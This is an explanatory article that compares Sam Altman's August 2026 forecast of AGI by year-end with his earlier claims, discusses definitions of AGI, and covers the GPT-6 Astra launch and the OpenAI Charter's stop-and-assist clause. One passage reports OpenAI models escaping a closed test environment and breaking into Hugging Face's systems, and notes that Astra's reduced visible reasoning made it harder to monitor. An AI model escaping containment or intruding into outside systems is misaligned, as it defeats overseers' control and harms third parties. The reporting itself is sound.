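# Sam Altman's August 2026 statement on AGI by year-end, compared with his earlier timeline claims

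## AGI, superintelligence and the parts of a timeline claim

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group since a restructuring in October 2025. A public benefit corporation has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Altman sits on both boards. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

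The Foundation and the Group share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Altman has discussed when AGI might arrive since 2015. In August 2026 he told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Comparing that statement with his earlier ones requires care, because people who give dates for AGI often differ on what the term means and what counts as its arrival.

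### Generality and level of ability

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans, or whole organisations of them, in nearly all fields. Both terms combine a claim about breadth with a claim about level, and the two need separating because a system can improve in level without gaining breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Making it even better at arithmetic would not bring it any closer to the breadth of a typical eighteen-year-old, who can do thousands of things passably without being the best in the world at any of them.

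Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, turned this into a grid. One side is performance, which they measure against adults who already have the skill in question. The other is generality, the range of tasks at which a system reaches a given level. The authors, from Google DeepMind, do not count a calculator as AI at all, but their grid has plenty of narrow systems at every height:

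| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
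| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; the chess engine Stockfish |

A general system qualifies for a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is a general system at the superhuman level. METR's *AGI*, a short brief from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the same threshold for superintelligence, which is performing better than all skilled humans at intellectual tasks. This threshold is lower than outperforming whole organisations, which can do things that none of their members could do alone.

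AGI's place on the ladder is less settled. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" best fits most existing definitions, which puts AGI three rungs below superintelligence. They place OpenAI's own definition at "Exceptional", only one rung below. Someone who uses OpenAI's definition can therefore expect superintelligence soon after AGI without assuming that progress will speed up in between.

The grid allows only two values for breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. The levels are also hard to measure. Percentiles of human performance require testing humans, and existing benchmarks lack robust human comparisons and miss parts of human cognition, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*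 (2026).

### The Charter definition

A threshold is what a system must be able to do for a claim to count as fulfilled. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI set its threshold by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues praise this definition for focusing on what a system achieves, regardless of how it works internally, and for offering economic value as a possible measure. But applying that measure requires settling several questions that OpenAI left open.

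OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI opens with "highly autonomous" systems, but it sets no minimum task length and no limit on how often a person may step in. A system that drafts a contract when a lawyer asks for one is less autonomous than a system that takes on the client and handles the whole matter, even if the two drafts are equally good. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which offers a framework for judging whether definitions of AGI could serve as public standards, marks the Charter wording down for leaving its position on autonomy unstated. The wording does require autonomy, so the fairer objection is that nobody knows how much "highly" demands. METR's own threshold is more definite, requiring the automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

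"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Aguilera Briones observes that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the specialist and the entire human population give different thresholds. Since the subject is work, the natural comparison is with people who do the job for a living. This is a much harder test than a comparison with the average adult, who could not carry out a tax audit at all. The phrase also does not specify how to measure performance. A system that writes slightly worse legal briefs at a hundredth of the price outperforms lawyers on cost but not on quality. OpenAI did not say which matters more, or how much human checking the output may need before the system no longer counts as outperforming humans.

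The word "most" may be the largest source of ambiguity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, singles out both that word and the question of which tasks qualify. One can measure "most" by tasks, jobs or wages and reach opposite conclusions. In a workforce of four engineers earning $150,000 a year each and six carers earning $40,000 each, a system that outperforms the engineers at everything and the carers at nothing covers 71 per cent of the wages but only 40 per cent of the jobs. A different system might outperform all ten people at four-fifths of their tasks but still need a person for the rest, so it would cover most of the tasks but no whole job.

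Read plainly, "economically valuable work" includes bricklaying, nursing and farming, so a system without a body would be at a large disadvantage. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on part of a problem without deciding that the part does not count. Most definitions leave out physical tasks, and Morris and colleagues recommend doing so, although they add that physical skill makes a system more general.

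The phrase also ties intelligence to pay. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, treats this choice as a value judgment because it implies that other kinds of work matter less. For example, people earn a wage for looking after someone else's children but not for raising their own. OpenAI also didn't fix a date for the comparison. If machines take over a kind of work and its price collapses, the work people earn money for changes, so a system could meet the definition for the economy of 2018 but not for a later one. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold from forecasting work that avoids this problem by specifying the automation of more than ninety per cent of the economic roles of 2025.

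Morris and colleagues also object that a definition based on economic value implies that somebody has to deploy the system before the value appears. The Charter's word "outperform" does not require that reading, since a system could outperform accountants in a controlled trial long before any firm used it for accounting. But a reader who takes the economic language literally, rather than as a description of ability, will want evidence from real workplaces.

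The definition also doesn't mention generality. Only the word "most" implies breadth, and the plural "systems" allows for a collection of specialized systems, each good at one kind of work, that together cover the economy. Many researchers would hesitate to call such a collection a general intelligence.

OpenAI has not always used this wording. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. Other companies have promoted their own meanings, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes; Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner and shareholder, has acknowledged a common view of AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks. That view is stricter than the Charter about breadth, because it requires "all" tasks rather than "most" work, but more lenient about level, because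 AI only has to match humans, not outperform them.

### The five parts of a timeline claim

A statement about when AGI will come has five parts, though speakers seldom supply them all.

1. The threshold, meaning what the system has to be able to do. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, shows how much hangs on it. Asked about machines that outperform humans at every task, the researchers gave a median date of 2047 for even odds. Asked about the full automation of labour, they gave 2116.
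2. The event. A company can build a system, release it or declare that it has reached AGI, and months or years may separate these. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society.
3. The target date, by which the event is to happen. Speakers often give it as an interval, the remaining time, and then the day of the statement matters: "within ten years" in 2016 and "within five years" in 2021 point to the same target date.
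4. The confidence. "Will", "could" and "I would not be surprised if" commit a speaker to very different degrees. A missed date counts heavily against somebody who was 95 per cent sure and hardly at all against somebody who gave it one chance in five.
5. The judge, who decides whether the threshold has been met. Aguilera Briones asks of any definition who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it, who may revise it and what each of them stands to gain. In the case of the Charter, OpenAI wrote the definition and holds the power to revise it.

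A predicted date for AGI can mislead if it isn't clear what is supposed to happen by then. In a hypothetical case, three people predict when AGI will arrive, and all of them mean a system that can do most office work. An engineer says 2030, meaning the first such system in a laboratory, and expects wide use by firms ten years later, in 2040. An economist also says 2030 but means wide use, and expects the laboratory system three years earlier, in 2027. The two disagree about both dates even though they named the same year. A civil servant says 2027, meaning the laboratory system, and expects wide use in 2030, which is the same forecast as the economist's.

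Real forecasts can seem to conflict in the same way. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both of whom may be correct. Sarma and colleagues also stress that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and the evidence.

### Why the kind of source matters

The same sentence about AGI carries different weight in a charter, a contract, an essay and an interview. A charter commits an institution, and OpenAI's now has some legal backing. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company's for-profit arm to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over the agreement. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings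 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general made the use of those principles a condition of not opposing the restructuring. Neither state added a test for deciding when a system is AGI.

Money depends on the wording of a contract, so the parties have reason to care about each word and about who gets to apply it. *Pathways to AGI* describes how Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed that independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Few people who talk about AGI in public accept that kind of outside check.

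A writer has time to revise a signed essay, so it is fair to hold the writer to its wording. That wording can still be imprecise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) refers to "truly general AI", AGI and superintelligence without defining any of them. In an interview, the speaker answers more spontaneously, somebody else frames the question, and in print a journalist usually chooses which part of the answer readers see. An interview can include a belief that a company's lawyers would have softened, or a loose phrase that the speaker would have corrected an hour later. One remark on its own seldom shows which it is.

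## The TIME interview and what Altman and OpenAI said around it

Altman made the year-end statement in an interview for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a long article that drew on extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders and that TIME published on 26 August. He told Heath that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. An internal system is a model that the public cannot yet use. One such model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched eight days after the article appeared.

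### The five parts of the statement

The target date is the clearest part of Altman's claim. The article appeared 127 days before the end of 2026, so people would still remember the claim when the date arrived.

The threshold is harder, because it depends on how Altman uses the word, which may not match the definition in OpenAI's Charter. He might call a model AGI if it makes discoveries in mathematics and biology, even if it does most paid work worse than the people who do it now. Or he might decide that a model that beats most office workers is not AGI because it cannot learn on the job. One clue is his remark at a preview for important customers, which Heath attended, that he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", according to Axios (2026). He called that "a very AGI-like thing".

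Altman therefore seems to count producing new knowledge towards AGI, although "AGI-like" stops short of the label. Predicting AGI by December would also have been odd if he thought Astra, which OpenAI already had, qualified, so he was probably thinking of a successor. He may instead have wanted to see what Astra invented before deciding whether it was AGI, but OpenAI was about to release Astra, and the system he described to Heath was internal.

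The claim requires only that such a system exist, not that OpenAI release or announce it. Another account of the interview differs. *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Latent Space, says Altman estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. If OpenAI finished a model on 20 December, tested it over the winter and called it AGI in March, a prediction about having the system would have come true on time, but one about declaring it would have failed.

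Release can take longer still. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI launched it in March 2023. With a similar delay, a model finished in December 2026 would reach the public in July 2027. Until then, most outsiders would have to rely on what the company told them about it.

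It is difficult to judge how sure Altman was. "Would have" sounds like a commitment and "estimates" sounds like a best guess, but both come from other people's summaries of what he said, which could easily have dropped an "I think" or a "probably".

Altman made the forecast, runs the company that has to build the system, and also decides whether the system counts as AGI. If he announces in December that OpenAI has AGI, the forecast will have come true by his own standard, whatever anyone else thinks of the model. Outsiders would learn that it had failed only if he admitted that nothing inside the company qualified, and they could conclude very little if he said nothing.

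### From July to early September

On 28 July, four weeks before the TIME article appeared, Altman discussed AGI on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best*. He called it very close and put GPT-5.6, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a report by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He also said that continual learning and the ability to carry out complex physical tasks were still missing.

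The second gap is very unlikely to be part of the year-end threshold. In the same interview, Altman predicted that robots would have a popular breakthrough like ChatGPT's in two to three years, between the summer of 2028 and the summer of 2029. A laboratory could have a very capable robot before the public does. But since Altman expects robotics to take that long and AGI to take five months, he is most likely using "AGI" to refer only to mental work, as most definitions do.

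Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended, is more troublesome. Today's language models do not do this by themselves. If a bookkeeper tells a model on Monday how her firm numbers its invoices, nothing inside the model changes, and on Tuesday she has to explain it again. Developers get round this by letting the model write notes to a file and read them later. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether that was good enough, or whether AGI required a model that itself learns as it goes. Brockman thought the mechanism was a detail. He cared whether the system as a whole could learn from its user and adapt, and he said written notes had taken the technology much further than anyone could reasonably have expected.

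By Brockman's standard, OpenAI may already have closed much of the gap. Altman seems to have wanted more, at least in July, when he listed continual learning among the things still missing even though models were already keeping notes. If he still held that view in August, his year-end claim required a research advance within four months, whereas if he had adopted Brockman's, it required only a better version of what OpenAI had. His known remarks to Heath don't show which view he held.

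On the podcast, Altman also said that people in 2019 would have called today's models AGI, which implies that the standard has risen as the models have improved. Someone who believes this can truthfully say that AGI is here by the old standard and still coming by a newer one. When asked how OpenAI would recover its training costs if competitors trained cheaper models on its output, Altman admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models. He was presumably referring to the models on which a December forecast would depend.

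Around 1 September, less than a week after the TIME article, Altman reportedly dismissed the term AGI altogether. *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*, a news article reproduced by the aggregator site AInauten, reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" some days before the launch. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) gives a longer version from a podcast, in which Altman also complained that nobody had defined AGI well and introduced the dismissal with the words "going to say it's like".

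Hermes is a weak source. It is a personal blog, a bot appears to write at least some of its posts, and this post puts the remark two days before the launch in its headline but "a few days" before it in the text. Still, the post agrees with the news report, so Altman probably did use the phrase. If the longer wording is accurate, it also sounds less like a considered position than the short one, because "I'm going to say it's like" suggests he was choosing a description as he spoke.

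Altman had not lowered his expectations of the technology, whatever he thought of the word. On 2 September, at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, he told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. He also expected progress on safety and alignment, or getting models to do what people intend, to set the pace from then on, and said companies such as his would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. Slower releases would make the year-end claim harder to check, because a system would spend longer inside the company, where few outsiders can examine it.

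### What Astra is and how OpenAI launched it

OpenAI released Astra, a general-purpose model that can operate a computer much as a person does, on 3 September. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's launch materials called it the best in the world at this. Until then, AI systems usually depended on connectors to use software. A connector is extra code that links an AI system to one program, so developers had to write one for each program, and many programs offer nothing to connect to. Astra can use the same screens, menus and buttons as a person, and Brockman described it to Stratechery as almost a universal connector.

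In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI said Astra could lay out a circuit board in a design program and draft a tax return from a wage statement. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such work in the real world without serious mistakes.

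Brockman traced this ability to November 2015, just before OpenAI began. The founders imagined an AI that would see the pixels on a screen and control the keyboard and mouse, and they thought such a system could take on any sort of task. That helps explain why people at OpenAI connect computer use with AGI, since a model that can open any program has access to nearly all the work people do at a desk. This access gives the model breadth, but does not guarantee that it can do the work well.

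Astra was also OpenAI's largest training run, and the first in which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. It used more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialized chips that AI companies use for training) at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. According to Latent Space, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki identified Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" that he had aimed to have by September 2026. This gave OpenAI a second dated target alongside Altman's. "Research intern" is also an imprecise standard, but it describes a job, so people who have supervised interns can form a view on whether the model does it.

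Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. According to Fried, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had delayed the launch to add safety tests. On 3 September it opened Astra only to a limited group of organizations and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers in the following days. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small number of trusted testers.

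Recent events had made this caution hard to avoid. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The report on AInauten says that the incident caused international concern and a pause in Astra's training. Astra was also harder to monitor than OpenAI wanted, because it can complete complicated tasks while writing down less of the reasoning that safety staff often read. OpenAI therefore also monitored the model's actions and tool use, which took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI正式发布GPT-6 Astra模型，限量开放* (2026).

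### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman ended the launch press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Reporters differed on how much he had claimed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman said Astra qualified as AGI. Franzen wrote that OpenAI thought the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and also quoted the Charter definition. Fried reported more cautiously that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, said of its arrival that "it might be about this model", and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

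Somebody at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI. Brockman avoided saying yes. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Frederic Lardinois reported the exchange for The New Stack, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes it. The answer supports Fried's version over the headlines, because Brockman gave his own opinion and was careful not to present it as the company's position.

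He had been vaguer still in the Stratechery interview, which he recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but that it had instead been blurry, with people using their own definitions. He thought the world was in some ways already in the AGI era, and that "most people's AGI threshold" would fall somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. He also used "one AGI" to mean the single product that OpenAI wants people to use both at home and at work, which is far from any of the usual definitions.

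Altman had put GPT-5.6 just short of the threshold in July, called one of Astra's expected abilities AGI-like, and predicted a system he would call AGI by December. Brockman's range of three models covers all of these systems, so it is compatible with almost anything Altman said that summer. But the two men made different claims. If Brockman was right on 3 September that OpenAI had already reached AGI, then by his standard Altman's forecast came true almost four months early. However, the forecast was about what Altman himself would call AGI, and he had not called Astra that in the remark to customers, so by his own standard it had not yet come true.

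Brockman also suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Siegler, who writes a column on the technology industry, noticed that Altman was presenting the moment in the same way, and doubted that everything would ever change in a single moment. Appealing to hindsight helps the speaker, because nobody at a product launch can check how people will remember the product in ten years. It may also be a fair way to describe a gradual process such as the Industrial Revolution, whose starting date people still dispute.

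No outside body had tested Brockman's opinion. He pointed to the American government's pre-release review of the model, but Constantin notes that this review is voluntary and is not advance clearance, and that Europe has no pre-release check. The review would have been of limited use in testing his opinion anyway, since whether a model is safe enough to release is a separate question from whether it is AGI.

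### Whether the prediction and the dismissal conflict

Within about a week, Altman predicted AGI by the end of the year and called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. These statements seem contradictory, because a forecast informs people only if its main term means something. If "AGI" means nothing in particular, TIME's readers learned nothing from hearing that OpenAI would have it by December, and Altman should not have presented the forecast as informative.

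It is also odd for Altman to call the term "AGI" irrelevant, because OpenAI's mission is about AGI. If he thinks AGI is only marketing, he seems to be saying the same about his company's purpose. Brockman's phrase "mission concept" at least avoids that problem.

Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no downside in using it to its advantage. He says the company did much to overload the term, partly by writing it into its agreement with Microsoft. He called the launch flippant and observed that, with AGI supposedly here, his computer still could not arrange to get his mother home from the airport. On this view, OpenAI's leaders use the term to get attention but disown it when asked what it means.

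The defence of Altman is that he predicted a system that *he* would call AGI. He can expect a system to meet his own standard by December and still think that the public argument over the word is a waste of time, without contradicting himself.

His record supports this reading. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred describing AI's progress in levels to asking whether a system was AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. That summer he told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported. Windows Central quotes him as saying "we never defined that" on the Big Technology Podcast. This was untrue if "we" meant OpenAI, whose Charter had contained a definition since 2018, but reasonable if he meant the whole field. Altman had therefore been criticizing the term for well over a year before he spoke to TIME, which makes the September remark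 look much less like an attempt to get out of his prediction.

Latent Space also complained about the term. It says it normally avoids discussing AGI timelines because the term is so poorly defined and nobody is held accountable for their claims, but it covered the TIME interview anyway. Writers who distrust the term still use it because their readers want to know about what it roughly refers to, and Altman is in much the same position when a journalist asks him about AGI.

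The defence is logically the better argument. Both remarks can be true, and the Axios interview shows that Altman still expected much stronger models after he had dismissed the label. But the more the prediction depends on a private standard, the less people can learn from it without knowing that standard, and Altman had given the public only hints, such as the importance of new inventions and the lack of continual learning. Without the standard, the prediction is only that OpenAI would soon have a model that impressed him considerably more than its existing ones. That is informative, because Altman sees unreleased models, but it is much less than most people would understand by "AGI by the end of the year".

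He could also have made the forecast more useful without defining AGI, by naming a kind of work and a month, as OpenAI did with Pachocki's research intern. For instance, he might have said that by December a model would carry out a research project from the first question to the finished paper without help. Critics could still have disputed whether this had happened, but they would have known what he had predicted.

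### The claim in early December

In the months after the launch, Altman spoke publicly about how fast AI development should go. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) asked him about the risk AI poses to humanity and the timing of OpenAI's share listing. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Slowing down for safety could cause OpenAI to miss its own forecasts. The year-end claim concerned an internal system, so later release dates would not affect it, but a pause in training would, and OpenAI had already paused Astra's training once that summer.

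On a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, released on December 6, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", Sanders (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so rapidly that people can no longer control or understand it. Like AGI, it has no agreed test. Altman gave no date for it and told his hosts that he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

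This remark makes it unlikely that Altman had quietly stopped believing the August forecast, since someone who thought AGI had slipped by several years would hardly describe the singularity as imminent. It does not show that the forecast had come true. The forecast was about one model inside one company, whereas the singularity is a claim about how fast AI changes the world, and a person can believe either without the other. His uncertainty about 2029 does not suggest that he was backing away from the forecast, because it is easier to predict what a model already under development will do in a few months than what later models will do to the world in three years.

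Most of what Altman said on the subject was about limits. He is not very confident that AI could improve itself without human input and have nothing go wrong for people, and he thinks governments will have to restrict how intelligent models may become relative to humans. He calls himself a natural accelerationist and found this hard to accept. He added that limits on self-improvement seemed more important to him than a rule letting everybody use a model before the company uses it for automated research. Without such a rule, a company could use a new model to build the next one while the public was still using an older one, which is when claims about an internal system are hardest to check.

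Newsweek published the article on 7 December, 24 days before the target date. Sanders does not mention Altman either announcing that OpenAI had the system he had predicted or withdrawing the prediction.

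## The OpenAI Charter and its sentence on an uncertain timeline

OpenAI's Charter has one sentence on when AGI will arrive. "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain," OpenAI wrote in April 2018. The sentence was still on its website in August 2026, when Altman told TIME that the company would have AGI by the end of the year. The two statements appear to differ, but how much depends on what OpenAI meant by the sentence and whether the Charter still reflects the company's view.

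### OpenAI's statements on timing from 2015 to 2023

The word "remains" suggests that OpenAI had been uncertain for some time. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) had already written that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". The named authors were Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, while Altman was co-chair with Elon Musk. The announcement described the end point as human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", which is broader than the Charter's "most economically valuable work" but leaves out physical jobs.

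Brockman and Sutskever were doubtful because AI had surprised people in both directions. Early researchers hoped that solving chess would show them how to build human-level intelligence, and extrapolating from chess would have led them to expect it too early. The solution was a search through a huge number of moves, which was much less general than they had hoped. Deep learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written for the task, then began to set records in many fields after decades of research. Anyone who had written it off would have missed the technique that later drove the field.

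The founders were therefore saying that success at one task had been a poor guide to how soon general ability would follow, not that human-level AI was far away. This is relevant to Altman's forecast too, because he seems to count new inventions towards AGI, and the ability to invent could also prove narrower than it looks. The comparison with chess is limited, though, because a model like Astra can already do many kinds of work.

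The Charter followed in April 2018, and OpenAI described it as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years. In the timeline sentence, OpenAI also promises that the Charter will guide it throughout AGI's development, so the sentence mainly explains why the company needed principles that would hold whatever the date. It gives no range of years or probabilities, so it is consistent with expecting AGI in 2025 or in 2100.

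OpenAI gave a timeframe in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off but that "we believe it could arrive this decade", which had about six and a half years left. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, so they must have thought AGI could come at least as early. But they might reasonably have written "could" even if they gave superintelligence only a 10 per cent chance by 2030. In a footnote they acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast the technology would develop, and said this was why they chose to prepare for the harder case.

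Leike and Sutskever's work plan is more revealing than the sentence about the decade. They wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027, by first building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then running it on vast amounts of computing power. For the plan to work, that system had to exist well before July 2027. This was a plan rather than a forecast, and they said they might not succeed. Doing one research job is also far from doing most paid work. Still, OpenAI was organizing a major project around the possibility of human-level AI research within four years, and it left the Charter's sentence unchanged.

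### Whether the Charter still stands

The Charter seems not to have changed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reported that it had stayed the same since at least March 2019, the date of an archived copy he checked. On 16 August 2026, ten days before TIME published its article, OpenAI's website still carried the definition of AGI, the timeline sentence and the promise to assist a rival.

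OpenAI also recommitted itself to the Charter in October 2025, when California and Delaware made this a condition of the company's restructuring. The agreement with the California Department of Justice gives only the Charter's web address, not its text, so if OpenAI edited the page, the two sides could disagree about whether the company had promised to keep the 2025 text or only to publish whatever its current Charter was. The mission is much better protected. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change. Neither rule mentions the OpenAI Charter. The "Delaware charter" in the agreement is the company's certificate of incorporation, a different document.

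Observers disagree about how much legal force this gives the Charter. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a summary of a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, describes the Charter as "remains binding", including the promise to assist a rival. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors the restructuring, is more cautious. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", but notes that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

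Both accounts can be right if "binding" means that the attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its agreement with them. A rival laboratory that wanted OpenAI's help probably could not sue for it. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, so enforcement would mostly depend on what that office chose to do.

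On 26 April 2026 Altman published a new statement of principles, which Euronews (2026) and heise online covered. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared it with the 2018 Charter and described him as rewriting the company's principles. The Charter has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Altman has five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He does not mention the Charter, give a timeline or repeat the promise to stop competing. The closest he comes to that promise is saying he expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further, which it could do while still competing.

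In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guided its work. The company therefore has two sets of guiding principles and has not explained how they fit together. But Altman did not withdraw the Charter, and he promised in the same essay that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its operating principles changed. It would be odd to make that promise while silently repealing the company's best-known principles. Not For Private Gain (2026) also treated the Charter as still in force in September. The Charter most likely stands unamended, although OpenAI now prefers to describe itself in other terms.

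The most recent statement, from 30 November, doesn't replace it either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to demonstrate enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but does not propose where to set the first limit or who would check that laboratories obey.

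The November proposal and the Charter both address the danger of a race that leaves no time for safety. The Charter would have OpenAI, on its own, stop competing with a responsible rival that was ahead, while the proposal would have all the leading laboratories accept the same limits so that the careful ones did not fall behind. A company that still planned to stop competing would need such a deal less, although it might want one in case the leading rival was not responsible.

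### How the stop-and-assist clause works

The promise to give way is known as the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI put it under "Long-term safety" and said it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race. The clause works in five steps.

1. Another project has to be trying to build AGI. OpenAI did not limit this to companies, so a government programme could count.
2. The project has to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". The Charter defines neither term and names no judge, which in practice leaves OpenAI to decide whether its own competitor qualifies.
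3. The project has to come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. As a typical trigger, OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", or a probability above 50 per cent within 24 months. It wrote that the trigger "might be" this, so the figure is an example and OpenAI could use another.
4. OpenAI then stops competing with the project and starts assisting it. Dropping out of the race would fulfil only half of the promise. Assistance could mean lending researchers or computing power, or sharing unpublished methods.
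5. The two sides work out the details in an agreement for that particular case. The rival therefore has to want the help, and it may not want a former competitor's staff inside its laboratory.

OpenAI later described the clause in milder terms in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which refers to "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing with them. Under the Charter's wording, OpenAI would help the project itself, which might include helping to build the AGI. Under the later description, OpenAI could send a few safety researchers and consider the promise kept.

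In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to say what it had done to prepare to use it. The group wanted the answer in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the restructuring agreements require. Preparation matters because competitors keep secret the information needed to estimate their chances of success, and because a company that first thought about the problem when a rival was two years from AGI could easily spend much of that time negotiating.

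It is also unclear what OpenAI's directors could consider when deciding whether to stop competing. California's agreement requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If the decision is a safety and security issue, the directors must ignore the cost to investors. If it is an ordinary business decision, they may weigh that cost, which would be enormous. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security". The clause appears under safety in the Charter, which is an argument for the stricter rule, but nobody has had to test it.

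The nonprofit that is supposed to keep the company to its mission has mixed incentives. It will receive additional shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where caution might be better. The company would be unlikely to grow tenfold if it stopped competing. The two boards are also not very independent of each other. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company.

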